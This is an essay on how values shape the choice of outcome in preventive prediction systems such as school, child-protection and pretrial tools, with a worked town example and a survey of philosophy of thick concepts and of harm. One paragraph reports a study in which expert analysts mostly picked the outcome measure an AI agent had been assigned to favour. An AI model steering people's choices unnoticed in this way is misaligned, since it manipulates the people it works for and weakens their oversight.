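# How values define the bad outcomes that preventive prediction systems try to avoid

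## What preventive prediction is and how an outcome gets defined

Preventive prediction means estimating the chance of a bad outcome in order to act before it happens. Hospitals do it to catch sepsis early, schools to find pupils who may drop out, and American courts to help judges decide whether to release someone before trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions with such tools for pretrial decisions. Some newer systems check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. The methods range from a simple points sheet to a large neural network, but with any of them somebody has to decide which outcome to predict, and they can't decide that from statistics alone.

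In a hypothetical town with 1,000 pupils, the council wants to "prevent bad outcomes" and has 100 places on a youth support programme. An analyst offers to train a model on the records of past pupils, rank the current pupils by risk, and give the places to the top 100. The council must first choose which outcome the model should predict. Its members suggest leaving school early, being arrested, and being admitted to hospital for self-harm.

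Each suggestion produces a different model, because different facts about a pupil are associated with each outcome, and each model produces its own list of 100 names. Suppose the school-leaving and arrest lists share 45 pupils, the school-leaving and self-harm lists share 20, and the arrest and self-harm lists share 12, with 8 pupils on all three. Then 231 pupils appear on at least one list, and the other 769 get no place whichever outcome the council picks. Eight of the 231 get a place in every case, and whether the other 223 get one depends on the outcome picked.

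Real data suggest that such a spread is plausible. *Childhood predictors of self-harm, externalised violence and transitioning to dual harm* (Steeg, Farooq and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,176 members of an English birth cohort at age 16. Of these, 755 had harmed themselves and 881 had been violent towards others, but only 154 had done both. The self-harm group was more often female and the violent group more often male, so a council that switched from one outcome to the other would probably also change how many places went to girls and how many to boys. These are self-reports, and only some of the episodes would have led to an arrest or a hospital admission, so the town's own lists could overlap more or less than this.

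The lists of people selected overlap more when the candidate outcomes measure nearly the same thing. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) used patient data with three candidate outcomes (total health costs, avoidable health costs and the number of active chronic illnesses) and searched over every way of weighting them. When the top 10% of patients were selected, more than half of those selected were the same under every weighting. But when only the top 3% were selected, the share of Black patients differed by more than ten percentage points from one outcome to another.

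### From a worry to a name on a list

The council is worried about something like a young life going badly wrong, which nobody can look up in a database. This is a *construct*, meaning the thing people care about and want to predict but often cannot observe directly. The three suggestions point to different constructs. Leaving school mostly affects the pupil's own prospects, an arrest may reflect harm to somebody else, and self-harm concerns the pupil's safety now. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the goals behind such systems often conflict, and that these conflicts are "not resolved by more data".

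The analyst needs a recorded quantity for the model to learn to predict, called the *target variable*. A target variable that stands in for a construct it does not fully match is a *proxy*. Arrest records, for example, depend on where the police patrol as well as on what pupils do. The council has to choose which mismatches to accept. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a firm that wants to find "good" employees. It could define them as the people who sell the most or as the people who are never late, and the second definition may count against poorer staff who live further from work. Schools can also define their outcomes in different ways. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, gave data scientists an exercise about finding "at-risk" pupils, with four outcomes to choose from: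 dropping out, a final-year average of C− or below, a suspension or expulsion, and course completion.

A *label* is the value of the target variable for one case, such as "left early" or "did not leave early". Most cases are easy to label, but some are not, such as a pupil who moves away in March and disappears from the register, or one who spends an evening at the police station and goes home without a charge. Somebody has to write a rule for these cases and decide how many wrong labels are tolerable. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who worked on animal health records and went through 20 to 30 rounds with vets to define disease. The data scientist was content to leave about 10% of diseases mislabelled.

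The outcome also needs a time window, the period within which it must happen to count. In the birth cohort, the share reporting both self-harm and violence was 3.7% at 16 and 6.8% at 22, in a slightly different set of respondents. A longer window therefore includes more cases, though many of them are further from anything a school programme could affect. An interviewee who worked on a maths teaching platform chose among windows of a lesson, a week, a semester and a year by asking where the effect of a given change to the platform could plausibly show up. That is a sensible engineering approach, but the council must still decide how far into a pupil's life its responsibility extends.

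The town also has to define the population, meaning the people to whom it applies the model. The register lists current pupils, but deciding whether the town also owes a place to a child it expelled last year requires a judgment about obligation. The people in the training records may also differ from this population. Another interviewee abandoned a model for coeliac disease after discovering that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, whereas the clinic meant to run the model on everyone who came in.

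The model gives each pupil a predicted probability between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 means that about 30 in 100 pupils with the same recorded characteristics would have the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one person can rank above another under one set of inputs and below them under a different set, so the council must decide whether, say, a brother's arrest may count against a pupil. It must also decide which future the probability describes. If mentors kept many struggling pupils in school in earlier years, the records show that those pupils stayed, and a model trained on those records will rate similar pupils as low risk. This effect of past interventions on the recorded outcomes is called *decision dependence*. An analyst who wants to predict a pupil's risk *without* a place on the programme has to specify that.

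A *threshold* is the predicted probability at or above which the intervention follows. With 100 places, the threshold is the hundredth-highest pupil's score, perhaps 0.25. Suppose the council has chosen school leaving as the outcome, that 120 of the 1,000 pupils would leave early without help, and that 45 of those are among the 100 flagged. The other 55 flagged pupils are *false positives*, cases flagged although the outcome would not have occurred. The 75 remaining leavers are *false negatives*, cases left unflagged although the outcome would have occurred. A lower threshold would produce fewer false negatives but more false positives. How to balance the two depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, and the number of places is itself a budget decision. Liu and colleagues note that more resources may serve a programme's goals better than a more precise ranking of who should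 receive the limited resources available.

The *intervention* is what the town does because of the prediction. The same list could lead to a weekly hour with a mentor or a visit from a police officer, and a false positive is much worse for the pupil if it leads to the police visit. A correct prediction also prevents nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues review school and university systems with differing results. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested weak effects or none. Some critics dispute that it is legitimate to base consequential decisions about people on such predictions at all.

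### How teams settle on an outcome in practice

Data science teams rarely work through this chain of decisions in order, starting from values. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months of fieldwork in 2017, during which one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp wanted to avoid losing dealers as customers, and its project manager asked for better-quality leads.

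Colleagues disagreed about what "quality" meant, but settled on defining a good lead for a dealer as a person whom that dealer would finance. To predict this, the team needed the dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. So it turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that varied by supplier. Business analysts then cited a rule of thumb in the trade that a score above 500 greatly improves a person's chance of approval. This let the team sort people into two classes, and "quality" came to mean a credit score above 500. The models did little better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company eventually halted the project.

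Each substitution was reasonable when the team made it, but they changed who stood to gain. Matching people to dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of a loan, but it would also have preserved the dealers' old preferences. The cut-off at 500 could have shut out everybody below it, though it might also have led dealers to consider customers unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas decline to rank the two versions, because the ranking depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about correcting dealers' biases. The staff did not explicitly debate such questions. The definition depended mainly on the available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business. This was a single commercial project, and it failed, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the company.

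The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues, with eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare, help to explain the drift. These people wanted a target variable that was valid, meaning that it captured the construct. They also wanted one that was simple, cheap, usable in other places and easy to predict. They bent on validity more readily than on prediction. One would not go ahead unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another began with heart problems as the outcome for diabetes patients, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. (That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.)

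A team in the invented town would face the same temptation. Among 1,000 pupils, hospital admissions for self-harm would probably be rare and therefore hard to predict, while dropping out is more common and the school already records it. If the self-harm model missed a fixed accuracy threshold, it would be easy to predict dropping out instead. A programme for pupils in danger would then become a programme against dropping out, though no one on the council had voted for that change.

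Guerdan and colleagues do not conclude that teams should fix every definition in advance. One interviewee built an essay-scoring tool around the most prominent accuracy measure in the literature, and only then discovered that the model almost never gave the top mark, however often pupils rewrote their essays. Trial and error exposed a fault that planning had missed, which is a good reason to let definitions change. It is a weaker reason to let the analyst change them alone, since a new definition that improves the accuracy figure can also replace the goal.

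Analysts increasingly have AI systems making these choices too. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, where past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes (decision dependence). In the child-welfare task, none of the six models tested in August 2026 accounted for this unprompted, and neither did 77% of the responses from five newer models. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the code was right 99–100% of the time, so the models can implement a good definition when given one. But people may not notice a bad definition. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour.

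### Four questions in one phrase

The goal "prevent bad outcomes" combines four questions that a council can answer separately, and a team that has answered one may easily believe it has answered all four.

The three suggestions are rival answers to the question of what is bad. Each already contains a judgement, since a council could also have named loneliness or boredom but did not.

When people call an outcome a harm or a risk, they compare it with an alternative course of events, the *baseline*. Leaving school at 16 for a paid apprenticeship is a bad outcome compared with going on to university, but a good one compared with another year of failed exams. The label "left early" is the same whichever baseline is used.

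Once a system covers more than one outcome, its designers have to decide how bad each one is relative to the others and weight it accordingly. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe a tool for prioritising housing services, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which adds up three predicted likelihoods for the next 12 months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. If the town simply added its own three probabilities, a percentage point of arrest risk would count as much as a percentage point of self-harm risk. The council may believe that it should, but it would be odd to adopt that view just because addition is convenient.

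A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests the system affects, including the people it makes predictions about. Here the stakeholders include the taxpayers who fund the 100 places, the teachers, the parents, the shopkeeper who would like fewer break-ins, and all 1,000 pupils. Stakeholders can disagree about whether an outcome is bad. For example, some of the pupils whom the school-leaving model flags will think leaving is their best option.

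## Whether an outcome can be called undesirable without a value judgement

A town's register can show that a pupil left school in March without anyone deciding whether that was good. Calling it undesirable is a value judgement, and more data will not change that. But teams rarely make the judgement this openly. They say that a model predicts "neglect", "abuse" or "poor health", terms that sound like plain findings but already imply that the outcome is bad.

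### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call concepts such as selfishness *thick concepts*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a thin word such as "bad" expresses condemnation of an act but gives almost no other information about it. "Selfish" normally expresses condemnation too, but it applies only if somebody put their own interests ahead of other people's. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label in 1985, held that the facts guide how people use a thick concept and that using it guides their actions.

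A teacher can observe that a nine-year-old has come to school without lunch three days running. Whether this is neglect depends on whether somebody failed to give the child what they ought to have given, and the answer may change if the family has no money or the child is keeping a religious fast. "Abuse" depends on standards in the same way. In 2020 Scotland removed the legal defence that parents could use for smacking, while England kept its own, so a smack that had become an assault in Scotland could still be lawful in England. Definitions of "health" also vary in breadth. The World Health Organization's 1946 definition requires complete physical, mental and social wellbeing, which few people have, whereas many people would count as healthy if health meant only having no diagnosed disease.

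Some philosophers think thick concepts such as "neglect" can be separated into a description and a value judgement. If they are right, a data team could predict whether the description applies and leave the council to judge whether it is bad. John McDowell, the usual source for the opposite view, argued that an outsider who could not see the point of a community's moral concept would be unable to apply it correctly to new cases. A baby left in a hot car, a child's untreated tooth decay and a seven-year-old online until three in the morning have little in common physically, but they are all neglect because somebody failed to care for a child. The encyclopedia treats the dispute as open. A model trained on social workers' past labels is roughly in the outsider's position. It may match their labels well for families like those in the files, but if McDowell is right, it should do worse on forms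 of neglect that nobody had yet labelled.

*A demanding test for thickly evaluative concepts in science*, a 2024 conference paper, considers the practical side of this question using the example of invasive species, which American policy defines partly by the harm they do. The paper notes that if the value judgement were easy to separate from the rest of the concept, biologists could use a value-free substitute and leave "invasive" to policymakers, but it concludes that the two are not easy to separate here.

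A thick concept can also rest on values that many people reject. The encyclopedia's examples include "lewd" and "chaste". An example from child protection is an English law of 1969, which made being "exposed to moral danger" one of the grounds for taking a child into care. The authorities often used this ground against girls who had had sex. A model trained on files from those cases might predict the label very accurately, but somebody who rejects that sexual morality would still object to using it.

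### Alexandrova's argument about mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claim* for findings that contain thick concepts, for example that long commutes go with lower well-being. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, political, aesthetic or prudential judgement ("prudential" meaning about what is good for a person). "Children in overcrowded homes are more likely to suffer neglect" is a mixed claim. So is nearly any risk score for a thick outcome, even if the analyst took the definition from a standard form and never thought about it.

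Her next premise is that values play an unusual role here. Values also influence which topics researchers pick, how they may treat their subjects, and how much evidence they demand before accepting a hypothesis (known as the problem of inductive risk). Even if researchers removed values from all of those decisions, the claim about overcrowded homes would still contain a value judgement, because the variable itself contains one.

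Researchers can try to avoid the value judgement by using a distinction Ernest Nagel drew in 1961 between endorsing a standard and reporting how far something meets it. They restate the finding as a conditional, such as "if neglect means X, then children in overcrowded homes are more likely to suffer neglect". They can assert this without believing that neglect means X.

Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition X. Using the community's own definition doesn't avoid this, because communities disagree internally and any rule for settling the disagreement is itself normative. Researchers can't study every definition either, because there are too many. For well-being alone, some theories define it as knowledge of God and others as a meditative state, and narrowing them down requires judging which are plausible.

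Researchers could also keep to the facts and leave values to philosophers and elected representatives. Alexandrova, who discusses this option more than any other, replies that researchers make evaluative choices throughout a study and learn about values by learning facts. For example, scholars who knew what happened to people after divorce came to see it as a possible chance for growth as well as a loss. That made it worth studying how people coped years later, as well as how lonely they were at the time. A strict division of labour would waste that knowledge, so she concludes that mixed claims should stay in science.

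She also thinks they are risky. One danger is *imposition*, where researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is *inattention*, where they do not notice that they have made a value judgement. She reports a UK Treasury economist telling a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

She proposes three rules. Researchers should make the value judgements in their measures explicit, and check whether the finding holds under the rival definitions that people actually defend. If it does not, they should put the choice of definition to a deliberation that includes scholars, the people doing the measuring, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of those affected. She models this on a consultation the UK's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012, which asked the public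 whether its draft measures of national well-being were complete and well balanced. A measure that survives this process has what she calls procedural objectivity, which means that it still contains values but they have been through open criticism.

The second rule would settle most cases in the invented town. The choice of outcome makes a difference to only 223 of the 1,000 pupils, so the council could decide the other 777 cases without agreeing on which outcome to use.

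The deliberation is the most contested part. In a review of *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, which contains a version of this argument, Besser finds the rules practical but suspects some readers will think Alexandrova moves disputes from philosophy to politics too quickly. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* goes further and argues that the compromise fails because its defenders rely on an unsupported premise when they treat political legitimacy as an addition to ordinary measurement. Alexandrova concedes that such deliberation is expensive and may not produce useful results.

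### The replies, and the conditional in particular

In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) gives the main published defence of the conditional and answers each of Alexandrova's objections. He argues that researchers could use the definition that most of the community accepts, or report how many people accept each one. They could also choose a definition because nobody had studied it yet, which is a reason of thoroughness rather than morals. Dividing the labour need not waste what researchers have learned about values, because elected representatives who ignored it would be doing their job badly. He adds that the conditional protects against both of the dangers Alexandrova describes, since researchers who use it state their definition without endorsing it.

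Reporting the spread of opinion is a better answer than following the majority because it avoids Alexandrova's objection. Following the majority is still open to that objection, since it is itself a rule for settling a disagreement.

Peters also questions whether values in a definition make the science value-laden. That depends on whether defining terms is part of science or comes before it, and he points out that where to draw this line is itself partly a value judgement. In his view, the values behind a definition play the familiar role of determining what gets studied. A researcher who defines well-being as life satisfaction, for example, has chosen to study life satisfaction. For a prediction system the question matters little, because the judgement affects who gets a visit whether or not it counts as part of science.

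In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, an essay in a student journal, Holroyd takes a middle position. Holroyd recommends stating findings as conditional on a definition, but denies that this makes science value-free. If an economist reports that class predicts lifetime savings, a colleague who thinks of class as occupation may misuse the result. Adding "if class means the class people say they belong to" prevents the mistake. But the economist still had reasons for preferring that definition, and some of them were moral.

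Holroyd also discusses a regress objection from David Ludwig, that the words in a definition may themselves need defining, and those definitions may contain further judgements. For example, "failure", "basic" and "needs" are all open to dispute in "failure to meet a child's basic needs". Holroyd answers that removing some of the judgements is still worth doing. A team can stop the regress by writing "missed two medical appointments", but this is a proxy and may no longer capture what the team cared about.

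Two more recent papers separate the choice of a definition from its use. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, points out that a claim can be mixed in Alexandrova's sense even if its content is purely descriptive. Public Health England at first counted any death after a positive Covid test as a Covid death, and later reported deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Officials chose the first rule to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic, which was a judgement about which error would be worse. Once they had chosen it, anyone could count the deaths without making a further value judgement.

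Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025), in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality*, make a similar case using "hypersegregation". The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced this term for cities where a minority scores at least 0.6 on four or more of five measures of residential segregation, each running from 0 to 1. Concern about the harms of segregation shaped the definition. Later researchers applied it to the 2000 census and found 29 metropolitan areas where Black residents were hypersegregated from white residents, two where Hispanic residents were, and none where Asian or Native American residents were. They did not need to disapprove of segregation to get these results, and the results would have been biased if disapproval had changed them.

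Once an outcome has been defined, values should not affect which cases are labelled with it. If a council draws on its values to define "left early" as leaving school before 16, an analyst who then relabels a pupil because she deserves a place in the programme corrupts the data. Alexandrova agrees that values should play no further part in accepting a hypothesis once researchers have settled the measures, the methods and the standard of evidence.

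### What happens to the conditional when a prediction triggers action

Suppose a child-protection agency visits any family whose predicted risk of neglect in the next year is 0.25 or more, and its analysts offer two definitions. One counts a child as neglected if carers miss two medical appointments. The other requires hospital treatment for an injury or illness that a doctor puts down to lack of care. The models give these predictions for two invented families:

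| | Chance of two missed appointments | Chance of hospital treatment due to lack of care |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Family B | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The analysts can truthfully report that family A's risk is 0.40 if neglect means missed appointments and 0.05 if it means hospital treatment. But the agency has to decide whether to visit family A. Under the appointments definition it visits A and not B, and under the hospital definition it visits B and not A.

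Neither conditional implies that the agency should visit a family. To get from a prediction to a visit, the agency needs a further premise, such as that missed appointments are bad enough to justify a visit when their probability reaches 0.25. That premise is an unconditional value judgement. The agency could avoid choosing between the two outcomes by visiting every family that either model flags, but it would then be judging that both outcomes justify a visit, and it would visit more families.

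The conditional can therefore report what a model does, but it doesn't let anyone run a preventive system without values. Peters could accept this, since he assigns value judgements to decision-makers and never claims that decisions can be made without them. The conditional is still useful to decision-makers, because a caseworker can interpret "40% chance of two missed appointments" much more easily than "40% risk of neglect".

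Alexandrova and Fabian also consider closeness to action in *Democratising Measurement*. They accept treating a thick concept as a mere technical term when a study is highly theoretical and far from any application, but they think it is irresponsible near policy or law, where the definition can change people's lives. Their example is research that measured well-being by life satisfaction, identified mental illness as its strongest determinant in the UK and urged the government to provide more cognitive behavioural therapy. Such advice can lead to coercion, for example when people must attend therapy to receive unemployment benefit. Preventive prediction is about as close to action as research gets, because its scores are meant to trigger action.

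### Whether one definition can be correct

None of this settles whether there is a right definition of neglect for the agency to find. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Alexandrova deliberately takes no position on it and offers her rules to people who answer it either way.

Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A realist can agree that a definition of neglect depends on a value judgement, but would add that the judgement may be mistaken. On this view, an agency that counted only injuries, and so ignored a four-year-old left alone for a weekend, would have defined neglect wrongly. Realism allows more than one definition, since a court and a paediatrician may need different ones.

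Expressivists hold that moral language mainly expresses attitudes such as disapproval and does not describe an independent moral reality. On this view, calling something neglect partly condemns it. The choice of definition is still not a whim, because expressivists can demand reasons for it and expose inconsistency. Lewens notes that a sophisticated expressivist such as Simon Blackburn does not equate careful moral reasoning with wishful thinking. Many expressivists will even call one definition correct, but they mean this as an endorsement, not as a report of a fact independent of people's attitudes.

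Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's. On this view, a definition of a bad outcome can be correct in one place and incorrect in another, with no further fact about which place has the better standard. But the town contains several communities, so a relativist on the council would still have to say whose standard the model should use.

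Disagreement between communities about what counts as neglect does not prove that there is no right answer, though people often infer relativism from it. In the 1850s doctors disagreed about whether cholera spread through foul air or dirty water, and those who said water were right. A relativist also needs to argue that the moral disagreement would survive if everybody knew the facts and reasoned well, and that the lack of any right answer explains this better than self-interest or the difficulty of the question.

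Many disputes about outcomes come from different factual beliefs or circumstances rather than different values. Two parents who disagree about whether a ten-year-old may walk home alone may simply have different beliefs about the traffic. Two councils with the same aim for children may set different ages for walking home alone because only one of them has a main road. Some disagreements would probably remain even if people agreed on the facts, and relativism is one possible explanation for these. Realists can instead say that people keep getting a hard question wrong, especially when they have something to gain. Agreement doesn't prove realism either, because people can share an attitude or a mistake.

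### Outcomes whose badness people dispute

In 2018 Juan Manuel Urtubey, then governor of the Argentine province of Salta, said on television that a system developed with Microsoft could predict five or six years ahead which girls were 86% "predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. The data included about 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires criticised the system's methods, including the use of test cases that nearly duplicated the training cases, which makes a model look more accurate than it is.

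Better testing would not have fixed the choice of outcome. Whether somebody became pregnant before 20 is a matter of fact, but the category groups a 12-year-old, whose pregnancy Argentine law treats as the result of abuse, with a married 19-year-old who wanted a baby. People who call teenage pregnancy bad may object to coercion, lost schooling, danger to the mother's health or sex outside marriage. These objections support different interventions, from prosecuting abusers to supplying contraception, and someone who objects to sex outside marriage may oppose the contraception. More people would agree that "a pregnancy she did not want" is undesirable, but hospital records would not show whether a pregnancy was wanted.

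People disagree about whether disability is in itself a bad outcome. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is a *mere difference*, which makes a life different without by itself making it worse, rather than a *bad difference*, which would make a person worse off even in a society free of prejudice against disabled people. She compares it to being gay, and accepts that it can involve losses. Critics reply that if she were right, there would be little wrong with causing a disability. Barnes answers that there can be other reasons not to cause one, such as the hardship of a sudden change and the wrong of interfering in somebody's life.

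Barnes's argument does not cover autism, but many autistic people make a similar claim about it, while some parents of children who will need lifelong care reject that claim. People who use a model to estimate a toddler's chance of an autism diagnosis need not take a side if their purpose is to offer help with speech. The bad outcome is then that a child who needs help does not get it. If the purpose is to prevent autistic people from being born, someone has to claim that autism is a bad difference, and the model's accuracy is not evidence for that claim.

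Even for suicide, deciding which deaths to prevent requires a value judgement where the law permits assisted dying. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act allows terminally ill adults to obtain a lethal prescription and provides that taking it under the Act is not suicide. A prevention model that uses official suicide records therefore leaves these deaths out. People who think every intentional death is a tragedy will say that the model misses cases. Supporters of the law will say that including these deaths would send crisis workers to people who had made a considered decision. The two sides can agree on the facts of a death and still disagree about whether the model should count it. Most people on both sides would want crisis workers to reach a suicidal 17-year-old after a break-up, so they agree on much of what the model should target.

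Forecasts of political protest cause sharper disagreement, because some of the people involved consider protest good. EMBERS, a project funded by the American intelligence community's research agency, issued forecasts of civil unrest in Latin America from 2012. The word "unrest" suggests a disorder to prevent, but many of the marchers would say they were exercising a right. A city could use the same forecast to provide first aid and divert buses, or to arrest the organisers beforehand. A city that wants only to prevent injuries should predict injuries, because a model that predicts protests will also flag peaceful ones.

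Almost everybody calls the death of a child bad, and they do not need to share a theory to do so, because a child who dies loses future pleasure, the chance to get what they want and nearly anything else that anyone has thought worth having. Calling it bad is still a value judgement, but it passes Alexandrova's test of holding under rival views, and a council can make it without a consultation. People will disagree again once the council narrows the outcome to deaths from neglect, because it must then decide whether to count a baby who died in bed beside a parent who had been drinking.

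## What makes an outcome a harm to someone

A harm always has a victim, so an outcome can be bad without being a harm. Many people think it is bad when a language dies with its last speaker, for example, though the loss may leave no particular person worse off. A person can also suffer a harm that nobody caused, as when lightning hits a child. A register of injured children therefore records harm suffered, while a register of abused children also attributes it to someone.

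People who run a preventive system also need a clear idea of harm to judge their own actions. A doctor who treats a patient because of a prediction, or a caseworker who takes a child into care, may leave that person worse off. Whether the intervention harmed that person depends on what "worse off" means, and especially on what their situation is compared with.

### Worse off than what

On the *temporal account*, an event harms somebody if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it (Richens, Beard and Thompson, *Counterfactual harm*, 2022). In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern offer a third account, on which, roughly, an event harms somebody if it causes them to end up below a default level of well-being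 when an alternative would have caused a better outcome.

Philosophers test accounts of harm on two kinds of difficult case. One is *pre-emption*, in which another cause would have had the same effect. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Nearly everybody would say that Alice harmed Bob. The other is failing to benefit someone. *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna, 2016) discusses Ben Bradley's example, in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

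| Account | Alice steals the clubs before Eve can | Batman keeps the clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off than before | Harm | No harm |
| Worse off than otherwise | No harm | Harm |
| Caused to be worse off than a default | Harm, if the default is that Bob keeps his clubs | No harm, unless the default is that Robin gets clubs |

The counterfactual account is wrong in both cases. It implies that Alice's theft doesn't harm Bob, because he would have lost his clubs anyway, and that Batman harms Robin by changing his mind, because Robin would otherwise have been better off.

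The temporal account passes both tests but faces other counterexamples. A drug that slows a fatal illness helps the patient, yet she is worse off in December than she was in January. A father who keeps his six-year-old out of school for a year may leave her no worse off than before, but most people would still say he harmed her. Unruh (2022) argues in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that these counterexamples only appear to be fatal and that the temporal account is more plausible than the counterfactual one. Her hybrid account also draws on non-comparative accounts, which treat being badly off as itself a harm. A non-comparative account alone has trouble explaining how a thief who steals half of somebody's lottery jackpot harms the winner, who is still rich.

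The third account gets pre-emption right because it uses a more permissive test for causes. Under the ordinary test, an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it. Beckers and colleagues use a test from Halpern's earlier work, which lets one hold some other facts as they actually were while imagining the action away. Eve did not in fact steal the clubs. If one holds that fixed and imagines that Alice doesn't steal them either, Bob still has his clubs, so Alice's theft caused the loss. Pre-emption can also involve machines, as in their example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, but it would be strange to conclude that the drone did them no harm.

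Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, he can reasonably expect them, so Batman harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A waiter in the United States who gets no tip is harmed if the default is the customary tip, while a waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip is not. In both examples, the two cases have the same causes and effects and differ only in the default.

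### The counterfactual account as a formula

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula that a computer can use. "Without the action" is vague, since a patient who does not get a drug might get a placebo, another drug or nothing. They therefore compare the action with a specific *default action*, which serves as the baseline. For outcomes that one can list, such as death and recovery, the harm is

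h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible value of y′. For outcomes on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the amount of harm.
- a is the action that the agent took, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, meaning facts that the action cannot change, such as the patient's medical history.
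- y is the outcome that actually followed.
- Y(ā) is the outcome that would have followed the default action, and y′ is one value it might have had.
- M is a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give the value of each variable from its direct causes and from random factors that nobody observes.
- P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar, given what comes after it. Here it is the probability that the default action would have led to y′, given what in fact happened.
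- U is the *utility*, a number for how good the result is by the affected person's own preferences.
- max{0, …} is the difference in utility if the person would have been better off under the default action, and zero otherwise.

Swapping the two utilities in the definition of harm gives the definition of benefit. Before acting, one can estimate the expected harm by averaging h over the action's possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Someone who only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

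### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The question is which treatment is more harmful.

The full calculation, in an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, assumes three independent hidden traits: half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Utility is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and the baseline is no treatment.

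Two treatments can both have an 80% recovery rate but differ in how much harm they cause. If 1,000 patients receive treatment 1, it cures 600. The other 400 are resistant to it, and 200 of them recover unaided while 200 die. The patients who die would also have died without the treatment, so it harms nobody. If the same 1,000 patients receive treatment 2 instead, 800 recover and the 200 who are allergic to it die. Half of those 200 would have lived if the doctor had done nothing, so the expected harm is 100 in 1,000, or 0.1. The harms of 0 and 0.1 match the paper's figures.

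The theorem also holds. Treatment 1 saves 300 patients who would have died untreated and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 400 and harms 100. Both treatments raise recoveries from 500 to 800, a net gain of 300.

An ordinary trial could not reveal the difference, because it would show 80% of patients recovering with either treatment and 50% with neither. The figure of 0.1 also depends on the allergy being unrelated to robustness. If only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if only robust patients had it, the harm would be 0.2. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so choosing between these figures requires knowing how the disease and the drug work. Richens and colleagues accept this, and their main results assume that the causal model is known. Without one, they can calculate only an upper limit on the harm.

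They report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and they want a machine to be able to make the same choice. They therefore subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse to harm the decision-maker is. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero.

### The causal definition and its different verdicts

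Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 2 is more harmful but disagree about the numbers. In their definition, an agent does x, which leads to outcome o with utility u(o), and there is a default utility d. The action harms the person if two conditions hold:

- u(o) is lower than d.
- There is an alternative x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

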